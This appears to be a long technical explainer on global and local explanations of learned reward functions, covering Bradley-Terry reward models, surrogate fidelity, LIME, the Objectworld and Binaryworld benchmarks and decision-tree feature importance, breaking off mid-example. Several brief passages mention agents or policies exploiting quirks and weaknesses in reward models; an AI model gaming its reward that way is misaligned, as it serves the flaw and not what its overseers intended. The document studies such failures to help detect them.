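# Global and Local Explanations of Learned Reward Functions

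## Learned reward functions, and what global and local explanations of them are

A reward function assigns a number to a state, action, transition or response, with higher numbers for more desired ones. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, the reward function defines the task. Designers fit a learned reward function to data, such as human demonstrations or human choices between two outcomes, instead of writing it by hand. The result is often a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights what it rewards. Researchers therefore try to explain it. A global explanation uses one simpler model to stand in for the whole function, while a local explanation covers a single output.

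Designers use learned reward functions because most tasks outside games are hard to capture in a formula. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) note that a hand-written reward can omit something users care about, or contain a quirk that an agent exploits to get high reward while behaving harmfully. With learning, no one has to write the formula by hand, but the learned function can also be wrong, in ways that no one wrote into it.

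### Rewards and policies

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "heater on below 70°F". The transition is how fast the room warms or cools, which physics determines.

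In general a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives a probability to each action $a$ in each state $s$, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the ways events may unfold, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. Language models fit a simpler version of this scheme, in which the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the reward is a single number that scores the response. In the standard set-up, no new state follows the response, so there are no later rewards to discount. A language reward model is a learned reward function that scores responses in this way.

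### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem, which Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) framed as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted the reward function because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A reward may still apply when circumstances change, whereas a copied policy reproduces what the expert did in the expert's circumstances.

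The designer first chooses an adjustable form for the reward, such as a weighted sum of features. Features are named, measurable properties of an input, like the distance to an object. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), most algorithms then repeat two coupled steps. Typically, one step finds a policy that does well under the current reward, and the other adjusts the weights so that the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than that policy.

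Demonstrations do not determine a unique reward, however. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is compatible with any demonstration. Ng and Russell treated this degeneracy as the key issue and proposed a heuristic of preferring rewards under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, under the usual assumptions, demonstrations in one fixed environment narrow the reward down only to a family of candidates specific to that environment, which is why its method lets the learner choose the environments in which the expert performs. Two learned rewards can therefore fit the same demonstrations equally well and have quite different explanations, both of them correct.

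### Learning a reward from preferences

The other common kind of data is the comparison. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt, or two clips of behaviour, and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, set out the standard model of such choices, which goes back to Bradley and Terry:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

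The prompt is $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training then minimises the average, over all the annotators' choices, of the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss on a pair is 0.31 when the annotator's choice has a reward one point higher than the alternative's, and 1.31 when its reward is one point lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

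The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score, or a separate constant for each prompt, leaves it unchanged. A raw score of 7.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on fresh comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. An explanation of why a response scores 7.3 may partly describe an arbitrary offset, but that offset cancels when we explain why the response scores higher than another response to the same prompt.

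Engineers usually build a language reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its output layer with a small linear layer that turns the network's final internal vector into one number. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, that vector has 4,096 entries. Tests of explanation methods often use a simpler approach, in which the experimenter already knows the true reward that generated the data and trains a network by regression to reproduce its values.

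### Why inspect the reward as well as the agent

The obvious way to check a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. But Michaud and colleagues point out that when the agent behaves badly, the observer cannot tell whether the reward was wrong or training failed to find a good policy for a sound reward. Inspecting the reward directly can distinguish the two, and people can do it before they deploy or even train an agent. Comparing the learned reward with the true one would also distinguish them, but people learn rewards when they cannot write the true one down.

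Michaud and colleagues also argue that objectives may be simpler than the behaviour that serves them. In an example they borrow from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city cannot predict the turns but can predict the destination. They expect the gap to widen as agents grow more capable. They do not think human objectives are simple, but they expect the complexity of those objectives to grow slowly, if at all. This is a conjecture, and how much it helps depends on the case. In a grid world with one goal square, the objective is plainly simpler than the behaviour. A language reward model is a network of the same kind as the policy it trains, so it is much less clear that the reward is easier to interpret.

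An inspector mostly hopes to catch a learned reward function relying on the wrong feature. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a car that learns its reward from human drivers. A dashboard indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes, and the learned reward comes to favour braking when the indicator is on. The problem doesn't show on the recorded drives, but a policy trained on that reward would probably be unsafe.

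### Global and local explanation, defined

"Explanation" is a loose word, and experiments need a tight one. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, who imitate preference networks with logic rules, provide formal definitions that suit learned rewards equally well. Let $f$ be the function to explain, $X$ the set of its possible inputs, and $T$ a model from some class $\mathcal{T}$ of candidates. Let $L(T,f,A)$ be the error of $T$ as an imitation of $f$ on a region $A$ of $X$, and let $\Omega(T)$ be the complexity of $T$, for instance its number of rules, the depth of a decision tree, or the number of non-zero weights. Then $T$ is an explanation of $f$ on $A$ if

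$$L(T,f,A) \le \inf_{T' \in \mathcal{T}} L(T',f,A) + \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Omega(T) \le \kappa$$

The first condition requires that no candidate imitate $f$ on $A$ better than $T$ does by more than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. The second caps the complexity at a level $\kappa$ that a person can still take in. Global and local explanations differ only in the region. For a global explanation, $A$ is the whole relevant region $X_{\text{rel}}$, such as all inputs on which people intend to use $f$. For a local explanation, $A$ is a ball around one input $x^*$:

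$$B_r(x^*) = \{x \in X \mid d(x,x^*) \le r\}$$

where $d$ measures distance between inputs and $r$ is the radius.

The definition is permissive in two ways. A global explanation has to cover only the inputs that someone has declared relevant. Also, the first condition compares $T$ only with other members of its own class. If the class contains only straight lines and $f$ is a parabola, the best line qualifies however badly it fits. Anyone who offers an explanation should therefore also report how large its error is.

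### Surrogates, fidelity and R²

The usual name for the simple model $T$ is a surrogate, and its fidelity is how closely its outputs match those of the original on a stated set of inputs. For comparisons, one can count how often surrogate and original pick the same winner. For numerical scores the common measure is R². Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, a review of models that adapt to context, write it with weights:

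$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E}{V}, \qquad E = \sum_i w_i\,\big(f(x_i) - T(x_i)\big)^2, \qquad V = \sum_i w_i\,\big(f(x_i) - m\big)^2$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the original's output at input $x_i$, $T(x_i)$ is the surrogate's output, $m$ is the weighted mean of the original's outputs, and $w_i$ is the weight of the input. $E$ adds up the surrogate's squared errors, and $V$ measures how much the original's outputs vary. Equal weights over a sample from the whole region give the ordinary, global R². Weights that shrink with distance from one input give a local R². A value of 1 means an exact match, 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the mean, and a negative value means it does worse.

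R² describes how well a surrogate fits a reward on a particular distribution of inputs. For example, suppose the reward has a single feature, $f(x) = x^2$, and the surrogates are straight lines. On inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is $x - \tfrac{1}{6}$, with an R² of 0.94. On inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best line is flat and has an R² of 0. The first line has an R² of about −6.6 on this wider range, although the reward has not changed. This matters in practice for learned rewards because training changes the distribution of inputs. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy can drift away from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Those weaknesses may well lie where nobody measured the surrogate's fidelity.

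A surrogate that fits well on average can also fit some regions badly. Yao and colleagues describe problems with fitting one global statistical model to mixed data. A dominant group can determine the fit, leaving a minority unrepresented. Several groups of equal size can produce an average that describes none of them. A trend that holds within every group can reverse in the pooled data (Simpson's paradox). These problems can also affect a surrogate, since it is a statistical model fitted to the reward function's outputs.

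### LIME

The best-known local method is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for explaining classifiers. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only queries the model and never looks inside, so it works just as well on a reward function. The explanation of $f$ at an input $x$ is the surrogate $g$, chosen from a class $G$ of allowed ones, that makes this sum smallest:

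$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The first term is the weighted local error, and the second is the complexity of $g$. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues use, $G$ contains linear models, and the error is

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

LIME first rewrites $x$ as a list of zeros and ones that a person can read. For text, each entry marks whether a certain word is present. LIME then makes many perturbed copies $z'$ by keeping a random selection of the ones, which deletes the other words. It converts each copy back into an ordinary input $z$ and computes $f(z)$ with the original model. The kernel $\pi_x$ weights each copy by its closeness to $x$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ a width (unrelated to the sigmoid function above). A copy at distance $\sigma$ gets a weight of 0.37,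 and one at twice that distance gets 0.02. The complexity term is zero for up to $K$ non-zero weights and infinite beyond that, so the explanation can include at most $K$ words. In practice, LIME picks the $K$ words with Lasso, a form of regression that drives small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. For a language reward model, the result would be a short list of words with the amount by which each raised or lowered the score.

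Each choice in this procedure can change the explanation. A large $\sigma$ makes the explanation nearly global, while a very small $\sigma$ leaves few copies with significant weight. Deleting words at random also produces broken sentences, and a reward model's scores for these may have little to do with how it scores normal prose. According to Yao and colleagues, such methods are most reliable when the model is nearly linear in the chosen neighbourhood and the perturbed inputs stay close to realistic data. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where $f$ is highly nonlinear even close to $x$. They suggest estimating how well the explanation fits the perturbed copies and showing the user that estimate.

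They also stress that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, since a feature can matter a lot overall but hardly at all near one input. They add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, which is true of a perfect match but not of a high R². The line $x - \tfrac{1}{6}$ has an R² of 0.94 on the range from 0 to 1, but at $x = 0$ its slope is 1 while the reward's slope is 0.

### Linear, additive and interacting rewards

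How well a simple global surrogate can do depends on how the reward combines its features. The easiest case is a linear reward:

$$R(x) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

In a linear reward function, each feature $x_j$ has the same weight $w_j$ at every input. The list of weights is a complete global explanation, and a good local explanation at any input will be the same list.

A reward can also be additive but curved:

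$$R(x) = \alpha + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Each feature still makes its own separate contribution, but the contribution follows a curve $f_j$. The thermostat's reward is an example with one feature. Three degrees of warming raise the reward from 0 to 1 if the room is at 66°F, and lower it from 1 to 0 if the room is at 71°F. Local explanations at these two temperatures correctly give opposite effects. A linear surrogate fitted to temperatures spread evenly around 70°F gives temperature a weight of zero. A graph of reward against temperature shows both effects, so a readable nonlinear global explanation exists, consisting of one graph per feature.

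Interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, are harder to explain. Suppose a reward has two on/off features and equals 1 when exactly one is on and 0 otherwise. Switching on the first feature adds 1 when the second is off and subtracts 1 when it is on. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear surrogate is the constant one half, with an R² of 0, and separate curves for the two features do no better. No score per feature can express this dependence, so the explanation has to include combinations of features, as a decision tree does with nested questions or a logic rule does with two conditions.

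*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the effect on LIME with the sentence "This is not bad." A neural network judged the sentiment positive, and LIME gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", because only the two words together produced the judgement. These weights are reasonable for that sentence, but it would be absurd to treat "bad" as positive in general. The same paper warns that local explanations may contradict one another for this reason, and that global ones are often unreadable or too simple to represent the original model.

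Which of these structures a reward has depends on the features used to describe it. A language reward model with a linear output layer is linear in its final internal vector, but this helps explain the reward only if one can interpret the vector's 4,096 entries. Conversely, the product of two features becomes a linear term if the product is itself defined as a feature.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

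Fidelity only compares outputs. An explanation usually also implies that the reward depends on one feature and not another, so changing the first would change the score. An explanation is faithful if such implications are true of the reward function itself, including on deliberately changed inputs.

A surrogate can match a learned reward's recorded outputs and still be unfaithful to it. In the car example, suppose the reward favours braking only when the dashboard indicator is on, and in every recorded drive the indicator is on exactly when the driver brakes. A surrogate that uses only the brake pedal then matches every output, with an R² of 1, but it would reassure readers about a reward that ought to worry them. The recorded drives cannot expose the error because the pedal and indicator always coincide. A counterfactual, which is an input changed on purpose to see how the reward responds,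 can expose it by having the pedal down and the indicator off.

A surrogate with a low R² may also correctly show that longer responses score higher, while leaving out most of what else matters. Yao and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness by running counterfactual tests, deleting supposedly important inputs, and repeating runs with small perturbations and new random seeds. Even a faithful explanation can focus on details that don't affect behaviour, because potential shaping, which adds a certain kind of term to a reward, changes the reward's values but not its ranking of policies.

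We still need experiments to determine when one simple model describes a learned reward faithfully over the whole relevant region, and how much curvature or interaction makes such a model fail. Experiments should also show what local explanations add where a global surrogate smooths over detail, what they miss or get wrong, and whether explanation methods can recover a structure that an experimenter has deliberately built into a reward. Rewards with a built-in structure are the natural place to begin, because the experimenter already knows what a correct explanation should find.

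## Objectworld and Binaryworld: two test rewards with known, nonlinear structure

Even a very small benchmark reward, meaning a true reward built with a known structure, can give a linear explanation trouble. Take one with two features, $a$ and $b$, each equally often +1 or −1 and independent of the other:

$$R = 2a + b + c\,ab$$

The constant $c$ sets the strength of the interaction. The quantities $a$, $b$ and $ab$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and no two of them are correlated, so the variance of $R$ is $4 + 1 + c^2$. A linear model can match $2a + b$. It gets nothing from the product, because for either value of $a$ the product is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, and the same holds for $b$. The best linear model is therefore $2a + b$ whatever $c$ is, and

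$$R^2 = \frac{5}{5 + c^2}$$

This is 0.83 at $c = 1$ and 0.36 at $c = 3$.

Writing the reward as $(2 + cb)\,a + b$ shows that the error arises because the coefficient of $a$ depends on $b$. At $c = 1$, this coefficient is 3 when $b$ is +1 and 1 when $b$ is −1, so the linear model's coefficient of 2 has the right sign for every input. At $c = 3$, it is 5 when $b$ is +1 and −1 when $b$ is −1. The linear model's coefficient is still 2, the average of these values, so it is wrong for every input and has the wrong sign when $b$ is −1.

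| $a$ | $b$ | Reward at $c = 3$ | Best linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 6 | 3 |
| +1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −4 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |

The linear model ranks the last row lowest, although only one combination has a higher true reward. Adding $ab$ as a third feature would make the model exact.

One can also look for an interaction directly. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for learned rewards by choosing a high and a low value for each of two features, holding all the others fixed, and computing

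$$\Delta^2 R = R(\text{hi},\text{hi}) - R(\text{hi},\text{lo}) - R(\text{lo},\text{hi}) + R(\text{lo},\text{lo})$$

Every additive reward gives zero here, even a curved one. The two-feature reward gives $4c$, which is 12 at $c = 3$.

### The rules of the two worlds

Objectworld comes from Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. An agent moves on a square grid, 32 by 32 in the main experiments, by stepping in one of four directions or staying put. Each action has a 30% chance of sending it in a random direction instead. Objects lie on random cells, and each has an outer and an inner colour. Let $d_1$ be the distance from the agent's cell to the nearest object with outer colour 1, and $d_2$ the distance to the nearest with outer colour 2. Then

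$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } d_1 \le 3 \text{ and } d_2 \le 2 \\ -1 & \text{if } d_1 \le 3 \text{ and } d_2 > 2 \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Levine and colleagues specify only the signs, and Rusu and colleagues use the values +1, −1 and 0. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) sets the penalty to −2. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) shortens the second distance to one cell.

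All the inner colours and the remaining outer colours are distractors, which the learner sees but which don't affect the reward. With $C$ colours, the learner receives $2C$ distances, one to the nearest object with each inner colour and one to the nearest object with each outer colour. In another version, it receives yes/no features for whether each of these distances is less than $d$ cells, for every $d$ up to the width of the grid. Twelve colours on a 32-by-32 grid give 24 distances or 768 yes/no features, and the reward depends on only two of the distances.

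*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) introduced Binaryworld as a harder test. Each cell of the grid is randomly coloured red or blue, and the learner's features are the colours of the nine cells in the 3-by-3 patch centred on the agent. The reward depends only on $n$, the number of blue cells in that patch. It is positive if $n = 4$, negative if $n = 5$ and zero otherwise. Jin and colleagues use the values +1, −1 and 0.

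Under this rule, no single cell is a good predictor of a patch's reward. Changing one red cell to blue can turn the best kind of patch into the worst, yet an all-red patch and an all-blue patch have the same reward. Objectworld's reward has a simpler structure. Jin and colleagues point out that its rewards are nonlinear but form separate clusters when the states are plotted by the two distances that determine the reward.

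### How linear and nonlinear learners did

The usual measure in these experiments is the expected value difference, which is the reward lost by acting on the learned reward function in place of the true one:

$$\mathrm{EVD} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi^*\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t)\,\Big|\,\hat{\pi}\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $\pi^*$ is the best policy for it, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the best policy for the learned reward. Levine and colleagues compute the score on the training grid and on four new grids with the objects in different places, since a learner that relies on the wrong features may do well on the training grid but badly on the new ones. They repeat every test in eight random environments.

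The linear learner in most comparisons is maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, or MaxEnt, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assumes a noisy expert who takes a path with probability proportional to the exponential of the total reward along it. Training raises the reward of states the expert visits more often than the current policy does, and lowers the reward of states the policy visits more often. MaxEnt can make these changes only by adjusting one weight per feature.

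GPIRL, a method by Levine and colleagues, still assumes a noisy expert but replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process. It predicts a state's reward from the rewards at a set of reference states, giving the most weight to those with the most similar features. Training also sets how much each feature counts towards similarity, so irrelevant colours can have no effect on the prediction.

On Objectworld, GPIRL needed 16 demonstrations of eight steps each to learn rewards that performed as well as the true one. With 32 demonstrations, it continued to do so as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. MaxEnt improved with more data but stayed behind GPIRL. It did worse with raw distances than with yes/no thresholds, because a weighted sum of distances cannot reproduce the reward's jumps at certain distances. A third method, FIRL (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2010), which builds features by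 joining simpler ones with "and", also did worse than GPIRL. The GPIRL paper attributes this to the noisy demonstrations, since FIRL assumes an optimal expert.

Wulfmeier and colleagues trained DeepIRL, a neural network with two hidden layers, by the MaxEnt method. On Objectworld, DeepIRL matched GPIRL but needed more demonstrations. On Binaryworld, DeepIRL reconstructed the reward map accurately from 128 demonstrations, while GPIRL got some familiar patches right and produced an overly smooth map elsewhere. GPIRL assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards, and Binaryworld violates this assumption about as strongly as possible. GPIRL would therefore need enough demonstrations to estimate the reward of nearly every one of the $2^9 = 512$ possible patches. The MaxEnt baseline failed on both worlds.

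Jin and colleagues improved the Gaussian process model by adding a second Gaussian process, which learns a new description of each state and passes it to the first. The positive, negative and zero states are thoroughly mixed in the original nine-colour description but form clusters in the learned one. GPIRL did acceptably on the Binaryworld grid it was trained on, but the two-layer version was clearly better on new grids.

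Levine and colleagues ran a third test in a driving simulator. Its true reward favours speed but penalises driving at more than twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle, so it again involves an interaction, this time between speed and distance to the police. With yes/no features, the older methods were only a little worse than GPIRL on the roads they had trained on, but here too they were much worse on new ones. Apparently, a linear reward can imitate an interaction well enough on one road by using features that happen to correlate with it there.

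### What Objectworld does to a global explanation

With the distances as inputs, a decision tree with three leaves can represent the true reward of Objectworld. The first split is at $d_1 = 3$, and states farther away get 0. The second is at $d_2 = 2$ and separates +1 from −1. With enough data, a tree-fitting algorithm should find a very similar tree, however many distractors there are.

A linear surrogate does badly even with the right thresholds supplied. Let $A$ be 1 when $d_1 \le 3$ and 0 otherwise, and let $B$ be 1 when $d_2 \le 2$ and 0 otherwise. The reward is then $2AB - A$. On a 32-by-32 grid with 50 objects in two outer colours, $A$ is 1 in roughly 48% of cells and $B$ in roughly 26%. If we treat the two as independent, the best linear model is about

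$$-0.25 - 0.48A + 0.96B$$

and its R² is about 0.55. That might pass for a fair summary of a complicated reward. But the model gives its highest score, 0.71, to cells near colour 2 alone, where the true reward is 0. Cells near both colours get only 0.23, and they are the only ones with a positive reward. The reader would learn that colour 1 is bad and should be avoided, and an agent that took this advice would never collect anything.

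The tree depends just as much on the distances. If the features were the row and column of the agent's cell, a tree could still outline every rewarded region on one particular grid, but it would need many leaves and would be useless once the objects moved.

### What Binaryworld does to a global explanation

Binaryworld's rule is just as short as Objectworld's when stated in words, but the features hide it. Suppose that each cell is blue with probability one half. Of the 512 patches, 126 have four blue cells and 126 have five. The mean reward is 0 and its variance is $252/512 \approx 0.49$. All nine cells play the same role, so the best linear model gives them equal weights, and it is therefore a linear function of the count $n$. The count has variance $9/4$, and its covariance with the reward is

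$$\frac{126}{512}\,(4 - 5) = -\frac{126}{512}$$

Squaring the covariance and dividing by the two variances gives

$$R^2 = \frac{(126/512)^2}{(9/4)\,(252/512)} = \frac{7}{128} \approx 0.055$$

The best linear model explains about 5.5% of the variance. Each blue cell lowers its prediction by about 0.11, so it predicts the highest reward, 0.49, for a patch with no blue cells, whose true reward is 0.

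A surrogate with only single-cell effects and pairwise interactions approximates this reward poorly. Swapping red and blue everywhere turns a count of 4 into a count of 5, which reverses the sign of the reward, so products of two cells (coded as +1 and −1) add nothing to the fit. Adding all 84 products of three cells as well raises R² only to 0.15. The product of all nine cells accounts for 49% of the variance.

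A decision tree that splits on one cell at a time can represent the reward exactly, but it needs 420 leaves, because it can stop early only after finding six cells of one colour, when the reward is certain to be 0. Logical rules are hardly better. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the learner of Choi and Kim, which writes a reward as a weighted list of conditions, each made of simple tests joined by "and". It had found a good reward on Objectworld with four conditions, but it did poorly on Binaryworld. They explain that an accurate list would need $2^9$ conditions. It would actually need only 252, because patches with zero reward need no entry, but that is still too many nine-part conditions for a person to read.

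When the number of blue cells is added as a feature, the tree shrinks to four leaves: at most three blue cells, exactly four, exactly five, and at least six. The linear model doesn't improve, because it was already a linear function of the count.

| Features | Best linear model | Smallest exact decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Colours of the nine cells | R² = 0.055 | 420 leaves |
| Number of blue cells | R² = 0.055 | 4 leaves |
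| "Exactly four blue" and "exactly five blue" | exact | 3 leaves |

The reward is the same in every row of the table. So it would be a mistake to call Binaryworld's reward inexplicable, or to say that linear models cannot explain it. The limit lies in the pairing of a reward with a set of features and a class of models. A small neural network happens to suit the nine raw colours, since it can add up the cells and then bend the result. One hidden layer with four units is enough to compute the rule exactly:

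$$R = [n-3]_+ - 3\,[n-4]_+ + 3\,[n-5]_+ - [n-6]_+$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This may be part of why DeepIRL did well. Levine and colleagues make the converse point about their own comparison. They chose tasks that are hard for linear learners, and they would expect MaxEnt to do about as well as GPIRL if someone supplied features in which the reward is linear. They add that this is often hard to ensure in practice.

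Fidelity also depends on the region, as with the parabola in the previous section. The reward equals $9 - 2n$ on patches with four or five blue cells, which make up 49% of the total, so a linear surrogate fitted and evaluated only on these patches would have an R² of 1. For a patch with three blue cells, it would predict +3, but the true value is 0.

Local explanations of this reward are accurate but hard to combine. At a patch with four blue cells, any single repainting lowers the reward, by 2 if a red cell turns blue and by 1 if a blue cell turns red. At a patch with five, any single repainting raises it. So the same blue corner cell counts in favour of the reward at one patch and against it at another that differs by one cell elsewhere. At patches with at most two blue cells or at least seven, no single repainting changes the reward, so a local method that tries only single changes would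 find that none of the nine cells matters. To make sense of these explanations together, a reader would have to notice that the patches differ in their number of blue cells.

### What a test with a known reward can show

Because the structure of these benchmark rewards is known, an experimenter can check whether an explanation is correct. On Objectworld, a good explanation should identify the two relevant colours and thresholds near 3 and 2, and leave out the distractors. On Binaryworld, it should recover the count, or at least show that no cell matters by itself. A ranking of features by importance would identify the relevant Objectworld colours but not the thresholds.

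However, the known structure has to show up in the data. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses a 10-by-10 variant of Objectworld with linear rewards, one of which favours cells whose nearest object is blue and penalises those whose nearest object is red. With the default random seed and five objects, the grid contains no blue objects, so the "blue-lover", as the paper acknowledges, only avoids red. No learner could recover the weight on blue from these demonstrations, so it would be unfair to mark an explanation down for omitting it.

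A good score on behaviour doesn't prove that the structure was recovered either. Rusu and colleagues compare five forms of reward on Objectworld, including a linear one and a neural network. The best by expected value difference is a function of the distance, measured in a curved (hyperbolic) space, between a state's features and one learned point. Along any straight line through the space of features, such a reward can rise and then fall, but it cannot dip and recover. With the distractors held fixed, the true reward does dip and recover, from +1 where both distances are 1 to −1 where both are 3 and 0 where both are 5. The form that led to the best behaviour therefore cannot equal the true reward, and an explanation of it that recovered the exact Objectworld rule would be wrong.

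The same paper shows how much harder checking becomes without a known reward. Rusu and colleagues also fit their models to the paths of 26 visitors in a museum gallery with 13 exhibits. Only the hyperbolic rewards showed clear interactions between exhibits. Nobody knows the visitors' true reward, so the researchers checked whether the same visitors tended to approach both exhibits in strongly interacting pairs. For the best model, the correlation was 0.52, with a p-value of 0.003 after a correction for overlapping pairs. This is decent indirect evidence. The comparison with the linear model, whose correlation was −0.07, adds little because a linear reward has no interactions to correlate with the visits.

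The most important limit is that an explanation method works on the learned reward, and the learned reward may differ from the true one. *CWAE-IRL* reports a visible case of this. On a 10-by-10 Objectworld, *CWAE-IRL* (2019) found that a network trained by the MaxEnt method overestimated the reward in various places. The learner of Choi and Kim allows a closer look, because its output can be read directly. Their true reward was +1 near both colours, −2 near colour 1 alone, and 0 elsewhere, and colour 3 was a distractor. The learned reward was the sum of these weights:

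| Condition | Weight |
|---|---|
| Colour 1 within 3 cells and colour 2 within 2 | 8.61 |
| Colour 1 within 3 cells, colour 2 not within 2 | −11.53 |
| The same, and colour 3 within 9 cells | −7.29 |
| Colour 3 not within 9 cells | 0.51 |

The overall scale does not matter, because multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Where an object of colour 3 is within nine cells, the learned penalty is 2.2 times the learned bonus, close to the true ratio of 2. Where no such object is that close, the ratio falls to 1.2. The learner found the true structure but also made the penalty depend on a colour that should be irrelevant.

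If the same reward were represented by a neural network, an explanation method that reported a dependence on colour 3 would describe the network correctly but appear wrong when compared with the true reward. A method that returned the two-colour rule would appear correct despite missing a real flaw in the network. To test the explanation method rather than the learner, an experimenter can apply it to the true reward, or first measure how far the learned reward departs from the true one and then score the explanation against the learned reward's outputs.

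## Decision trees and LIME on the same learned reward

Most learned reward functions have no known rule to check an explanation against, so an inspector needs another reason to trust the explanation. Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos proposed agreement between two explanations as such a reason in *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes*, a paper for the May 2019 FLAIRS conference on AI. They explain the same reward globally and locally, then check whether the two explanations rank the features in a similar order.

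Michaud and colleagues give the fullest later summary of Russell and Santos's paper from the 32nd FLAIRS Conference (2019). Their co-author Stuart Russell is a different Russell. Russell and Santos fit decision trees to a reward function, then use a measure called Gini importance and LIME to find which features matter across all states and which matter for the reward of a single state. They argue that if the two rankings are well correlated, people can trust these features as an explanation. Jenner and Gleave describe the method similarly in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022), and *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) adds that the tree imitates a neural network.

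These summaries omit the calculations, so the account below is reconstructed from the standard form of each technique. Its numerical examples are illustrations, not results from the 2019 paper. The summaries also leave open whether LIME queries the tree or the original reward function. If it queries the tree, agreement between the two shows only that LIME's explanation is consistent with the tree, which could still be a poor imitation of the reward function. The examples assume that LIME queries the original, which is a more demanding test because its results can contradict the tree.

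### How a decision tree ranks features

To imitate a reward function with a decision tree, one samples states and computes the function's reward for each. The fitting algorithm starts with all the states in one group. It tries every yes/no question about a single feature, such as whether a distance is at most 3, and splits the group by the question that makes the rewards within the new groups most similar. It then splits each new group the same way, until the rewards in a group are all equal or the tree reaches a size limit. The final groups are the leaves, and the tree's output at each leaf is the average reward there.

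Gini importance measures how much each feature contributed to this sorting. Suppose a question divides a group of $n$ states into groups of $n_L$ and $n_R$ states. Let $V$, $V_L$ and $V_R$ be the variances of the rewards in these three groups, and $N$ the number of states in the whole sample. The feature in the question then earns a credit of

$$\frac{n}{N}V - \frac{n_L}{N}V_L - \frac{n_R}{N}V_R$$

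A feature's importance is its total credit over the tree, usually divided by the total for all features so that the scores add up to 1. The name comes from trees that sort items into classes, where the formula replaces variance with Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group belong to different classes. If a reward is 1 in a fraction $p$ of states and 0 in the rest, its variance is $p(1-p)$ and its Gini impurity is twice that.

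The two-feature reward from the previous section, with an interaction of strength 1, makes a convenient example:

$$R = 2a + b + ab$$

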